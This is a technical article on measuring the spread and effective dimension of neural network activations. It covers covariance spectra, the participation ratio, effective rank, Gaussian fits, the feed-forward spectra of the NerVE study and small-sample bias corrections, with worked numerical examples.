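# Effective dimension and spread of neural network activations: covariance measures, Gaussian fits and reference distributions

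## Activations, covariance and what spread can mean

An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at a given layer for a given input, and the spread of a network's activations is how much these vectors differ from one input to another. A large network produces an activation at every layer for every piece of text, which is far more than anyone could read, so researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) reduce them to summary statistics. Most of the common summaries start from the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates of the vectors vary together. Researchers can use it to measure how large the variation is and how many directions it occupies. Together with the mean, it also defines a Gaussian (normal) distribution that can be used to approximate the full set of vectors.

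Most of the examples come from language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the embedding passes through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron. Each layer takes as input a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and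 the tokens before it.

### The activation matrix and its covariance

Stacking n activations of d coordinates each gives the activation matrix, with n rows and d columns. Neuroscientists build the same kind of matrix from brain recordings. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses one definition for both fields, with a row for each input or stimulus and a column for each neuron.

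Take a toy network with two coordinates, and four tokens whose activations are (6, 5), (2, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 4). The mean is (4, 3). Centring subtracts this mean from every row and leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of the first coordinate is the average of its squared entries, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and the second coordinate has the same variance. The covariance between them is the average of their products, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance off it, so its rows are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). In matrix notation Σ = XᵀX/n, where X is the centred activation matrix. (Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which here would multiply every entry by 4/3.)

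These four points stretch along a diagonal rather than along either coordinate axis. The eigenvectors of Σ recover that diagonal. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, and the list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the covariance spectrum. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these eigenvectors and usually keeps only those with the largest eigenvalues.

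Without centring, the same arithmetic gives eigenvalues of about 28.9 and 1.1, and the leading direction points almost exactly from the origin towards the mean. Its share of the variation then appears to be 96% instead of the true 80%. Some published measures omit centring. For example, *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) defines a layer's entropy using ZZᵀ, where Z is the raw activation matrix, with no centring in the formula.

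Eigenvalues are also useful in the residual stream because rotation doesn't change them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it, rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation would, however, change the variance of each coordinate. Turning the toy data by 45 degrees, for example, changes the variances from 2.5 and 2.5 to 4 and 1.

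### Size, number of directions, volume

"More spread out" can mean at least three things. Total variance measures size. It is the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ, and it equals the average squared distance of an activation from the mean. Effective dimension measures how many directions share that variance, regardless of the total. The determinant of Σ, the product of the eigenvalues, measures volume. Its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that Σ describes. The table applies all three measures to some invented spectra, using the participation ratio, a soft count of directions, as the effective dimension.

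| Covariance spectrum | Total variance | Participation ratio | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 4 | 81 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 36, 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 2,304 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The spectra 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, 1, 1, 1 have the same total variance, but the first has equal variance in all four directions, while the second has most of its variance in one. Doubling every activation's distance from the mean turns 9, 1, 1, 1 into 36, 4, 4, 4. This quadruples the total variance and multiplies the determinant by 256, but doesn't change the effective dimension. The ellipsoid for the spectrum 4, 4, 4, 0 has zero volume because the activations don't vary in one direction.

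Flattening of this kind is routine in practice. After centring, n rows can vary in at most n − 1 directions. Chun and colleagues measured a layer of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with 483 sentences and 4,096 coordinates. The covariance matrix therefore has at least 3,614 zero eigenvalues and a determinant of zero, whatever the activations are. Computing a nonzero volume requires adding something to the eigenvalues or discarding the directions with no variance, and the result depends partly on that choice.

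Real models differ widely in the effective number of directions along which their activations vary. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, computed participation ratios at the final layer of six language models. The ratio was 1.4 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, and 113 for Pythia-70m, a smaller model with 512. These figures don't show which model's activations have the larger total variance.

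### Which vectors go into the rows

A covariance matrix describes the rows of data it is computed from, and there are several reasonable choices of rows for a language model. Suppose the four toy tokens come from two short texts. Text A is (6, 5) followed by (2, 1), and text B is (5, 2) followed by (3, 4).

| Rows | Eigenvalues | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text A | 8, 0 | (1, 1) |
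| Tokens of text B | 2, 0 | (1, −1) |
| All four tokens, pooled | 4, 1 | (1, 1) |
| Last token of each text | 2.5, 0 | (1, 3) |

The zeros appear only because the example is so small, since two rows can vary along only one direction, but the changes in size and leading direction are not artefacts of the small example. For texts of equal length, the pooled covariance equals the average of the covariances within the texts plus the covariance of the texts' means. Here both texts have the mean (4, 3), so all of the pooled spread comes from within the texts, and averaging each text into one vector would leave no spread.

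When all the rows come from a single text, their spread measures how differently the model represents the parts of that text. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) takes the activations for one prompt at one layer, centres them across token positions and computes the covariance of each token with every other token. This matrix has one row and one column per token instead of per coordinate, but its nonzero eigenvalues match those of Σ up to a constant factor, so any summary of them that ignores overall scale is the same for both matrices. Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, Eliasof found that effective rank (another soft count of directions) falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then rises.

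A single prompt does not represent all prompts well, however. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a study of methods for faster text generation, reports that the entropy of hidden states varies greatly between prompts in the first and last layers. Filtering the tokens beforehand cut that variance by 48.4% in layers 0 to 6, so some of the variation between prompts depends on the choice of tokens.

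Pooling tokens from many texts shows more broadly where the model's activations lie for text of that kind. Quemy recorded activations over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and estimated covariance matrices from 20,000 sampled positions. The pooled spread mixes differences between topics with differences between neighbouring words, and long texts count for more unless the sampling corrects for length.

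Keeping only the last token gives one row per text, so the spread describes how the model's activations differ between whole texts. The usual justification, given in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), is that the last token's vector draws on every token before it and so can summarize the text. Chun and colleagues kept only the last token because their sentences differed in length.

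Studies disagree about how well the last token summarizes a sequence. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found it less informative than an average or concatenation of several tokens, and reports similar patterns with a weaker signal from its own informal trials. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), however, found that scoring the last token worked better in every case than taking the maximum score over all tokens. It also warns that intermediate tokens have their own means and spread, so directions estimated from them would differ from last-token directions. These comparisons mostly concern classifier performance, so they are weak evidence about which rows give the right covariance matrix, which depends on the question being studied.

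Skean and colleagues use "prompt entropy" for the spread of tokens within one prompt and "dataset entropy" for the spread across prompts after averaging each prompt into a single vector. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the model, wide spread within prompts promotes wide spread across them. The toy texts have wide spread within prompts and none across them, so this link does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

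Confusing one choice of rows with another can reverse a finding. Chun and colleagues used last tokens as rows and found that dimensionality in Llama 3 increases towards the middle layers and then decreases. Eliasof used the tokens of one prompt as rows and found a decrease followed by an increase. The rows may not fully explain the difference, because the models, texts and estimators also differed, and a few extreme tokens can produce a dip too. But the two studies measured different things, so neither refutes the other.

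### The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance

A mean and a covariance matrix do not determine a distribution in general, since very different clouds can share both. They do determine one if the distribution is a multivariate Gaussian. A random vector is multivariate Gaussian when every weighted sum of its coordinates follows the ordinary one-dimensional bell curve (counting a constant as a bell curve of zero width). With mean μ, covariance Σ and d coordinates, its density is

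p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

To sample from the Gaussian, one draws d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, multiplies each by the square root of a different eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, places each result along the matching eigenvector, and adds the mean. The surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids whose axes lie along the eigenvectors.

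The Gaussian fit to a set of activations is the Gaussian with their sample mean and sample covariance. For the four toy tokens, it has its centre at (4, 3), a standard deviation of 2 along (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 1 along (1, −1). The token (6, 5) is 2.83 units from the centre and (5, 2) is 1.41 units away, but both are at distance 1.41 after dividing the offset along each direction by that direction's standard deviation. This rescaled distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, is the square root of the quadratic expression inside the exponential. The entropy of a Gaussian is a constant plus half the logarithm of det(Σ), so a Gaussian with a larger volume has a higher entropy. If any eigenvalue is zero, Σ has no inverse and the density formula is undefined.

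Every set of activations has a Gaussian fit, even one that looks nothing like a Gaussian, such as four isolated points. Whether the activations of real models look Gaussian is an empirical question.

### What researchers use the summaries for

Researchers most often use these measures to compare layers, as above, or to compare models or stages of training. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, counted directions to decide between two hypotheses. They trained small transformers on sequences generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. A model that tracked every joint state of the five would need activations varying in 242 dimensions, while a model that tracked each process separately would need 10. During training, the number of principal directions required to cover 95% of the variance fell to about 10, compared with the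 135 expected if the model tracked joint states. The test is persuasive because both predictions could be calculated from theory in advance, which is not possible for natural text.

*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) similarly compared small networks that differed in how far ahead they had to predict. The participation ratio of the last hidden layer dropped once the prediction horizon was long enough, and the horizon needed for this drop was proportional to the size of the environment.

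Covariance also helps researchers choose a subspace for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to test what information the activations contain. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) projects activations onto their 64 leading principal components before fitting probes, on the grounds that a few components capture most task-relevant variation and that dropping the rest reduces noise.

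Quemy's results are evidence against treating that as a general rule. Two directions account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer. When he kept only the 32 leading directions, which account for 99% of the variance, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 29.3 to 269. He also shifted the activations by equal amounts along various directions. The model's predictions changed by 0.12 nats on average for the eight directions of largest variance, 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. Large variance is therefore not evidence that the model uses a direction, though 64 components may well be enough for a probe for rhetorical questions, which needs less information than the model's full prediction does.

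A Gaussian fit can also flag unusual activations. One baseline in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits a single Gaussian to residual-stream activations and scores each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. It estimates the mean from safe texts only, but the covariance from the full training pool. It also adds a small constant to every eigenvalue of Σ before inverting it, because a direction with zero variance would otherwise make the distance undefined.

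## Measures of effective dimension from covariance eigenvalues

The participation ratio and the effective rank each summarize a covariance spectrum as a single number, which need not be whole. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, interprets such a number as how many uncorrelated directions of equal variance would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. For example, an effective dimension of 3 means that the variance is about as spread out as it would be over three equal directions. Spread can be defined in several ways, however, and the resulting effective dimensions can differ by a factor of hundreds for the same spectrum.

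All the measures below depend only on each eigenvalue's share of the total variance. For eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, the share of direction i is pᵢ = λᵢ/(λ₁ + … + λ_d). The table applies the measures to the spectrum 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, which sums to 20 and gives shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero eigenvalues | 1 to d | 6 |
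| Effective rank | exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − … − p_d ln p_d) | 1 to d | 3.95 |
| Participation ratio | 1/(p₁² + … + p_d²) | 1 to d | 3.03 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 1 to d | 2 |
| 90% threshold count | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 1 to 0.9d, rounded up | 4 |
| Decay exponent α | fit of λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) | 0 upwards | about 1.45 |

### What each measure computes

The participation ratio is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, here 400/132 = 3.03. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals n. As one of these equal eigenvalues shrinks to zero, the ratio falls smoothly from n to n − 1, which is why Chun and colleagues call it "softer" than the rank. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) rewrites it as r/(1 + s²/μ²), the rank r with a penalty for unevenness, where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the nonzero eigenvalues. In the example, r = 6, μ =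 3.33 and s² = 10.9, so the ratio is 6/1.98 = 3.03.

The participation ratio also has a probabilistic interpretation, which *Channel concentration of critical quantum geometry* (2026) gives for a distribution in physics. If we draw two directions independently, each with probability equal to its share of the variance, the participation ratio is one over the probability that they are the same. In the example, this probability is 0.33.

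Computing the participation ratio doesn't require finding the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries. For the four toy tokens of the previous section, the ratio is 5²/(2.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 2.5²) = 25/17, or about 1.47.

The measure came from physics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Bell and Dean, who studied atomic vibrations in glass in 1970, and to Gao and colleagues, who applied it to recordings of many neurons in 2017. Physicists still use its reciprocal to distinguish states that extend over a whole material from states concentrated on a few sites.

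Some signal-processing algorithms try to make a matrix's rank as small as possible, which is hard because rank takes only whole-number values. Roy and Vetterli (2007) therefore proposed a continuous version in *The Effective Rank*. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. The entropy is zero when one direction has all the variance and ln d when all d directions have equal shares. In the example, the entropy is 1.37 and the effective rank is 3.95.

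Roy and Vetterli define effective rank using the singular values of a matrix. For a centred activation matrix, these are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues up to a constant factor, and taking square roots makes the shares more even. The formula therefore gives 5.36 for the example when applied to the activation matrix, compared with 3.95 for the covariance matrix. Two papers that report an "effective rank" may differ by this much only because they apply the formula to different matrices.

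In machine learning, the effective rank is also called RankMe. Garrido and colleagues gave it that name in 2023, when they used it to predict how well pretrained networks would perform on later tasks. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes RankMe from covariance eigenvalues, using one activation vector per text, taken at the last token, and tracks it through training.

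Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is called stable because a small perturbation of the matrix barely changes it but can greatly change the ordinary rank, as *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) explains. Adding a seventh direction with variance 0.001 to the example raises the rank from 6 to 7 but the stable rank only from 2 to 2.0001.

The threshold count is the number of leading directions needed to cover a chosen fraction of the variance. Here the first four eigenvalues add up to 18 of 20, exactly 90%, so a 90% threshold gives 4. An 80% threshold would give 3, and a 95% threshold 5. Del Giudice calls such rules "often arbitrary", and Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*.

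The decay exponent α describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. If they follow a power law, a plot of log λᵢ against log i is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues report power-law spectra in language models and call the exponent α-ReQ, after earlier work on vision models. A larger exponent means faster decay and so fewer important directions, whereas larger values of the other measures mean more. A straight-line fit to the six example eigenvalues gives α = 1.45, but six values are too few to show whether a power law holds.

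For eigenvalues that follow an exact power law with exponent α, Recanatesi and colleagues derive a participation ratio of ζ(α)²/ζ(2α), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. This gives 2.5 directions for α = 2 and 5.7 for α = 1.5. The formula assumes infinitely many eigenvalues and holds only for α above 1, because otherwise the total variance grows without limit as directions are added. At α = 1, the participation ratio is 32 with 768 coordinates and 48 with 4,096.

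### Why the counts always fall in the same order

In the example, rank exceeds effective rank, which exceeds the participation ratio, which exceeds stable rank. This happens for every spectrum with unequal nonzero eigenvalues, because the four numbers belong to one family. The Rényi entropy of order q is

S_q = ln(p₁^q + … + p_d^q)/(1 − q),

and its exponential is an effective number of directions. At order 0, every nonzero share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the sum is the rank. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the Shannon entropy, which gives the effective rank. At order 2 it gives the participation ratio. As q goes to infinity, only the largest share matters, and the result is 1/p₁, the stable rank.

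The reason for the ordering becomes clearer with a different way of writing the same numbers. Pick a unit of variance at random and note the share of the direction it lies in. In the example one would note 0.5 half of the time, 0.25 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each effective number is one over some average of the noted shares:

| Average of the noted shares | Value here | One over it |
|---|---|---|
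| Harmonic mean | 0.167 | rank, 6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.253 | effective rank, 3.95 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.33 | participation ratio, 3.03 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | stable rank, 2 |

For positive numbers, the harmonic mean is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean, which is at most the maximum. Taking reciprocals reverses the order. All four agree only when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The threshold count and the decay exponent are outside this family, and the threshold count can exceed the effective rank, as it does here.

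*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves the middle inequality, between effective rank and participation ratio, and concludes that the two measures characterize effective dimensionality similarly. This is true for many spectra, but not for those with a long tail of small eigenvalues.

### Spectra with long tails

Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and a thousand others are 0.001 each. Half of the variance lies along one direction, and the other half is spread evenly over a thousand. The second row of the table shows the case where that second half is spread over ten thousand directions.

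| Spectrum | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank | 90% count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1,000 of 0.001 | 2 | 4.0 | 63 | 801 | 1,001 |
| 1, then 10,000 of 0.0001 | 2 | 4.0 | 200 | 8,001 | 10,001 |

The large eigenvalue has a share of 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the sum of squared shares, while the thousand small ones together contribute 0.00025. The participation ratio is therefore about 1/0.25 = 4 and barely depends on how many directions share the tail. The effective rank is √(2 × 2,000) ≈ 63 and keeps growing as the tail splits further. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes that, across the whole family, measures of lower order give more weight to small eigenvalues.

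The tail still affects the participation ratio through its total variance. Deleting the thousand small eigenvalues would lower the ratio from 4 to 1. The participation ratio is therefore not a count of the large eigenvalues, since this spectrum has only one. A spectrum of four equal eigenvalues would also have a participation ratio of 4.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same ambiguity in an effective number computed from frequencies instead of eigenvalues. They asked 15 language models for metaphors about time, counted how often each image appeared, and took the exponential of the entropy of those frequencies. They point out that an effective number near 2 could mean two equally common images, or one dominant image and many rare ones. Among responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, but 85% of the responses used the image of a river and no second image was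 dominant. They therefore reported the largest share alongside the effective number. For a covariance spectrum, this would mean reporting the stable rank alongside the participation ratio or the effective rank.

### Which measure suits which question

Stable rank shows whether a single direction dominates. The participation ratio is a good default when the main directions are of interest, and *BenchScope* (2026) uses it for that reason. The paper estimates how many independent things a set of AI benchmarks measures. An overcount would make the set look broader than it is, so the lower of two reasonable counts is safer.

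Effective rank is more useful when weak directions could matter, and Quemy's results for GPT-2 small showed that they can in language models. But its sensitivity to weak directions also makes it sensitive to noise. Del Giudice stresses that effective dimension does not distinguish signal from noise, and that adding measurement error raises it. Small eigenvalues are also hard to estimate from limited samples. A high effective rank could therefore reflect many weak features, a lot of noise, or both.

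The threshold count is the right choice when someone plans to discard directions, because it shows how much variance is lost. Schaeffer and colleagues used it this way when they reproduced an earlier paper, which had plotted text embeddings (vectors that represent whole responses) along their two leading principal directions and described two clusters. In the reproduction, those two directions covered only 25–41% of the variance, and covering 90% took 60 to 110 directions.

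None of these numbers measures the size of the spread. Of the 12 topics in the same data, responses about time had the smallest total variance within each model, but the second-highest effective rank and the highest participation ratio. These responses were close together but varied in many directions. Someone asking whether outputs are becoming more alike would probably want total variance here.

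These measures also do not determine the shape of the data. Del Giudice gives the example of an ellipsoid with one long axis and two shorter ones, which has an effective dimension of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc. He also distinguishes effective dimension from intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near a point.

A raw count can mislead when comparing models of different widths, because its maximum is the number of coordinates. One alternative is the decay exponent, which has no such maximum. Another is to divide the count by its maximum, which gives a fraction of the available directions.

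The names of these measures vary between papers, so it helps to check the formula. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, while Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, call it "hard rank".

### NerVE: spectra inside feed-forward layers

The most detailed use of these measures on language models is *NerVE*, a later study by the same two researchers (Jha and Reagen, 2026). It examines the multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network, in each transformer block. This network expands the residual-stream vector (from 768 coordinates to 3,072 in GPT-2 small), applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back to the original width. Common choices of function are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a similar but smooth function. *NerVE* compares the covariance spectrum of the expanded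 vectors just before and just after the nonlinear function.

They used four metrics. Spectral entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank. The participation ratio is as above. The other two are new here:

- Eigenvalue early enrichment measures how top-heavy the spectrum is. For each k, take the share of variance in the k leading directions and subtract k/D, where D is the number of coordinates. Average the differences over all k and double the result. Equal eigenvalues give 0, and a single dominant direction gives nearly 1.
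- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the list of shares changes across the nonlinear function, from 0 for no change to ln 2, about 0.69.

The spectrum 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 has an early enrichment of 0.48. Appending six zeros raises this to 0.74, while the participation ratio and the effective rank stay the same. Early enrichment therefore depends on how much of the available width is unused. Jha and Reagen also considered a fitted power-law exponent but decided against it because it requires choosing which part of the spectrum to fit, and that choice is hard to keep comparable across widths.

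Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models with 125 to 350 million parameters and Llama-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion, all from scratch. The rows were all the tokens in a batch. In standard GPT-2 models, the spectrum was top-heavy before the nonlinear function. After the function, entropy and participation ratio were higher and early enrichment was lower, throughout training and with both GELU and ReLU. The same pattern appeared in an image classifier with no attention layers.

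Jha and Reagen's four metrics use sorted eigenvalues and no eigenvectors, so they show a flatter spectrum without identifying which directions gained variance. They therefore don't quite establish Jha and Reagen's description of this as reinjecting variance into inactive directions.

The counts depended heavily on where the model applies LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard mean and variance. The table gives the median participation ratio across the 12 layers, measured after the nonlinear function, for GPT-2 models with three feed-forward widths.

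| Feed-forward width | LayerNorm before each sublayer | LayerNorm after each sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 | 95 |
| 3,072 | 1,002 | 240 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 | 71 |

With LayerNorm first, wider models used more directions, but not quite in proportion to their width. The participation ratio fell from 38% of the width to 30%. With LayerNorm last, the widest model's participation ratio was about 1% of its width.

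Removing LayerNorm made the choice of nonlinear function matter more. In the early layers of the GELU model, enrichment stayed near 1 and the divergence near 0, so GELU barely changed the spectrum. In the first two layers of the ReLU model, the participation ratio was roughly 20 to 300 times higher after the nonlinear function than before it. Removing LayerNorm raised perplexity from 2.71 to 3.22 in the GELU model, but only from 2.77 to 2.99 in the ReLU model.

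However, a large increase doesn't by itself indicate a good result. Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models with three optimizers, the rules that update the weights during training. AdamW, the usual choice, produced the largest increases across the nonlinear function, but mainly because the spectrum in early layers had collapsed before it. Muon produced the smallest increases. In the 350-million-parameter model, perplexity was 33.2 with AdamW and 25.7 with Muon.

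A higher participation ratio was associated with better performance, both within training runs and across widths. Within a single training run, the participation ratio before the nonlinear function had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss at all eight widths tested. Across the eight widths, the final participation ratio after the function had a correlation between −0.89 and −1.00 with perplexity, depending on the nonlinear function and whether the model had LayerNorm. These correlations don't show that the extra directions caused the improvement.

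Loss falls during any successful training run, so anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. A wider network has more parameters as well as more dimensions in its activation space.

Comparing models of the same width is more informative. Jha and Reagen tried different constraints on the feed-forward weights of a GPT-2 model without LayerNorm. Constraining the weight vectors to a sphere gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.12. Limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix gave a participation ratio of about 200 and a better perplexity, 3.00. Early enrichment stayed high in the model with the higher participation ratio, so a few directions still dominated its variance.

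Computing only the leading eigenvalues saves time but can distort the participation ratio. In *NerVE*, the better of two approximation methods used the leading 512 and still had an error of 54% in the participation ratio after the nonlinear function. A likely reason is that the omitted eigenvalues, though small, together hold much of the total variance, as in the long-tail example.

Jha and Reagen seem mistaken to recommend the participation ratio over spectral entropy when total variance matters. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number changes neither measure, as they note in their summary of the metrics.

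The link with performance looks different across models from different developers. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, computed effective rank and participation ratio for eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, dividing each measure by its largest possible value. Models with higher values on either measure tended to score lower on three benchmarks, though none of these correlations was statistically significant. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on one benchmark of multi-step reasoning, although Qwen-3B had much lower values on both measures. The two studies measured different vectors, and eight models is a small sample. Still, a measure can track loss within one training recipe without being suitable for ranking unrelated models.

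## Errors from small samples and from the choice of coordinates

An effective dimension computed from a few hundred activations is usually too low. A set of n centred activations varies in at most n − 1 directions, so neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank can exceed n − 1. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured participation ratios just before language models began to answer, using 200 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. Vera notes that this limit (here 199) can bias such estimates. Estimates are also too low when the true value is well below the limit, because sampling noise makes the eigenvalues look more unequal than they are.

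### How sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose activations come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so all d true eigenvalues equal 1. In a finite sample, some directions show more variance than others by chance. The first principal direction is the one with the most variance in the sample, so the largest eigenvalue comes out too large. The smallest comes out too small for the same reason.

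When d and n are both large, the Marchenko–Pastur law places the nonzero sample eigenvalues between σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)², where c = d/n and σ² is the true variance. When there are more coordinates than samples, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero (see the summary of the law in *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, 2026). The table applies the law to 4,096 coordinates, where the true participation ratio is 4,096.

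| Samples | Zero eigenvalues | Range of the others | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 483 | 88% | 3.7 to 15.3 | 432 |
| 4,096 | none | 0 to 4 | 2,048 |
| 40,960 | none | 0.47 to 1.73 | 3,724 |

Even with ten samples per coordinate, the largest sample eigenvalue is almost four times the smallest, although the true eigenvalues are all equal. The sample eigenvalues average 1 and their squares average 1 + c, so the participation ratio in the last column is d/(1 + c). Its reciprocal is therefore 1/n + 1/d, where d is the true participation ratio.

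### The bias of the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues derive a similar relation that doesn't require equal eigenvalues. They treat the data as P inputs and Q neurons drawn at random from a much larger population of each. This suits brain recordings, where an experimenter can show only some of the possible images and record only some of the neurons. Let γ be the participation ratio of the whole population. The naive estimate, computed directly from the sample covariance, then satisfies on average

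1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

This has the same form as the formula for electrical resistances in parallel, so the naive estimate is smaller than any of P, Q and γ. In a language model, researchers can record every neuron in a layer, so the 1/Q term disappears. For a true value of 200, the relation gives the following estimates.

| Inputs | Naive participation ratio | Share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
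| 100 | 67 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 98% |

The 1/P term comes from pairing each input with itself. If every activation vector has the same length and centring is ignored, the reciprocal of the participation ratio is the average squared cosine (a measure of alignment between 0 and 1) over all pairs of inputs. With 100 inputs there are 10,000 ordered pairs, including 100 self-pairs, each with a squared cosine of 1. If the other 9,900 pairs average 0.005, or 1/200, the total is 100 + 49.5 = 149.5. The average is then 0.01495 and the participation ratio is 67. The self-pairs make up 1% of the pairs but two thirds of the total. In an infinite population, their share would be vanishingly small.

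Chun and colleagues derive the relation for large P, Q and γ, ignoring centring and assuming that all inputs produce activations of equal length and all neurons respond with equal overall strength. When the lengths differ, the 1/P term becomes 1/(ψP), where ψ is roughly the fraction of inputs that produce long vectors. If a tenth of the inputs accounted for nearly all of the squared length, 1,000 inputs would cause as much bias as 100 equal ones, and a true value of 200 would again be estimated at about 67.

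They also assume that the inputs are independent draws. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents probably give a worse estimate than the table suggests.

When every measurement uses the same number of inputs, the naive estimate still rises with the true value, so comparisons between layers or conditions usually keep their order, but the differences shrink. With 200 inputs, true values of 20 and 200 would give estimates of 18 and 100. Vera reports that the main patterns across prompting conditions were stable in subsamples of 25 to 200 questions, and also compares the trends with those from nearest-neighbour estimators. Such checks support the comparisons but don't show that the values are accurate, because a biased estimate can preserve the order at every sample size.

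Comparisons between studies with different sample sizes are less reliable. A model with a true effective dimension of 200, measured with 100 inputs, would appear to have fewer dimensions (67) than a model with a true effective dimension of 100, measured with 1,000 inputs (91).

### Averaging only over different inputs

Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias in the example. The remaining 9,900 pairs average 0.005, and the reciprocal is 200. Chun and colleagues apply this idea to the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio, which are both averages of products of activations. They include only products in which all the input indices differ and all the neuron indices differ. Centring makes the formula longer, because subtracting the mean brings further inputs into each product. The full version combines up to four different inputs and two different neurons at a time, so it needs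 at least four inputs.

The method computes the ordinary sums and subtracts the terms in which indices coincide, because summing over unequal indices directly would be slow. This takes about as much computation as the naive estimate. When all neurons are observed, only the input indices need to be unequal.

The corrected estimate still has a small bias, because its numerator and denominator are each right on average but their ratio generally isn't. It also varies more from sample to sample than the naive estimate, according to Chun and colleagues' approximate formulas. The same principle extends to sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues. Effective rank depends on the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so this method doesn't correct it directly.

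The first test of the estimator used artificial data. Each input and each neuron had 50 random features, and the activation was the dot product of the two feature vectors plus a little noise, so the true dimension was 50. One set of tests varied the number of inputs with the number of neurons fixed at 100, and another varied the number of neurons with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range, with a very small bias at the smallest sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the paper's relation gives a naive estimate of about 29.

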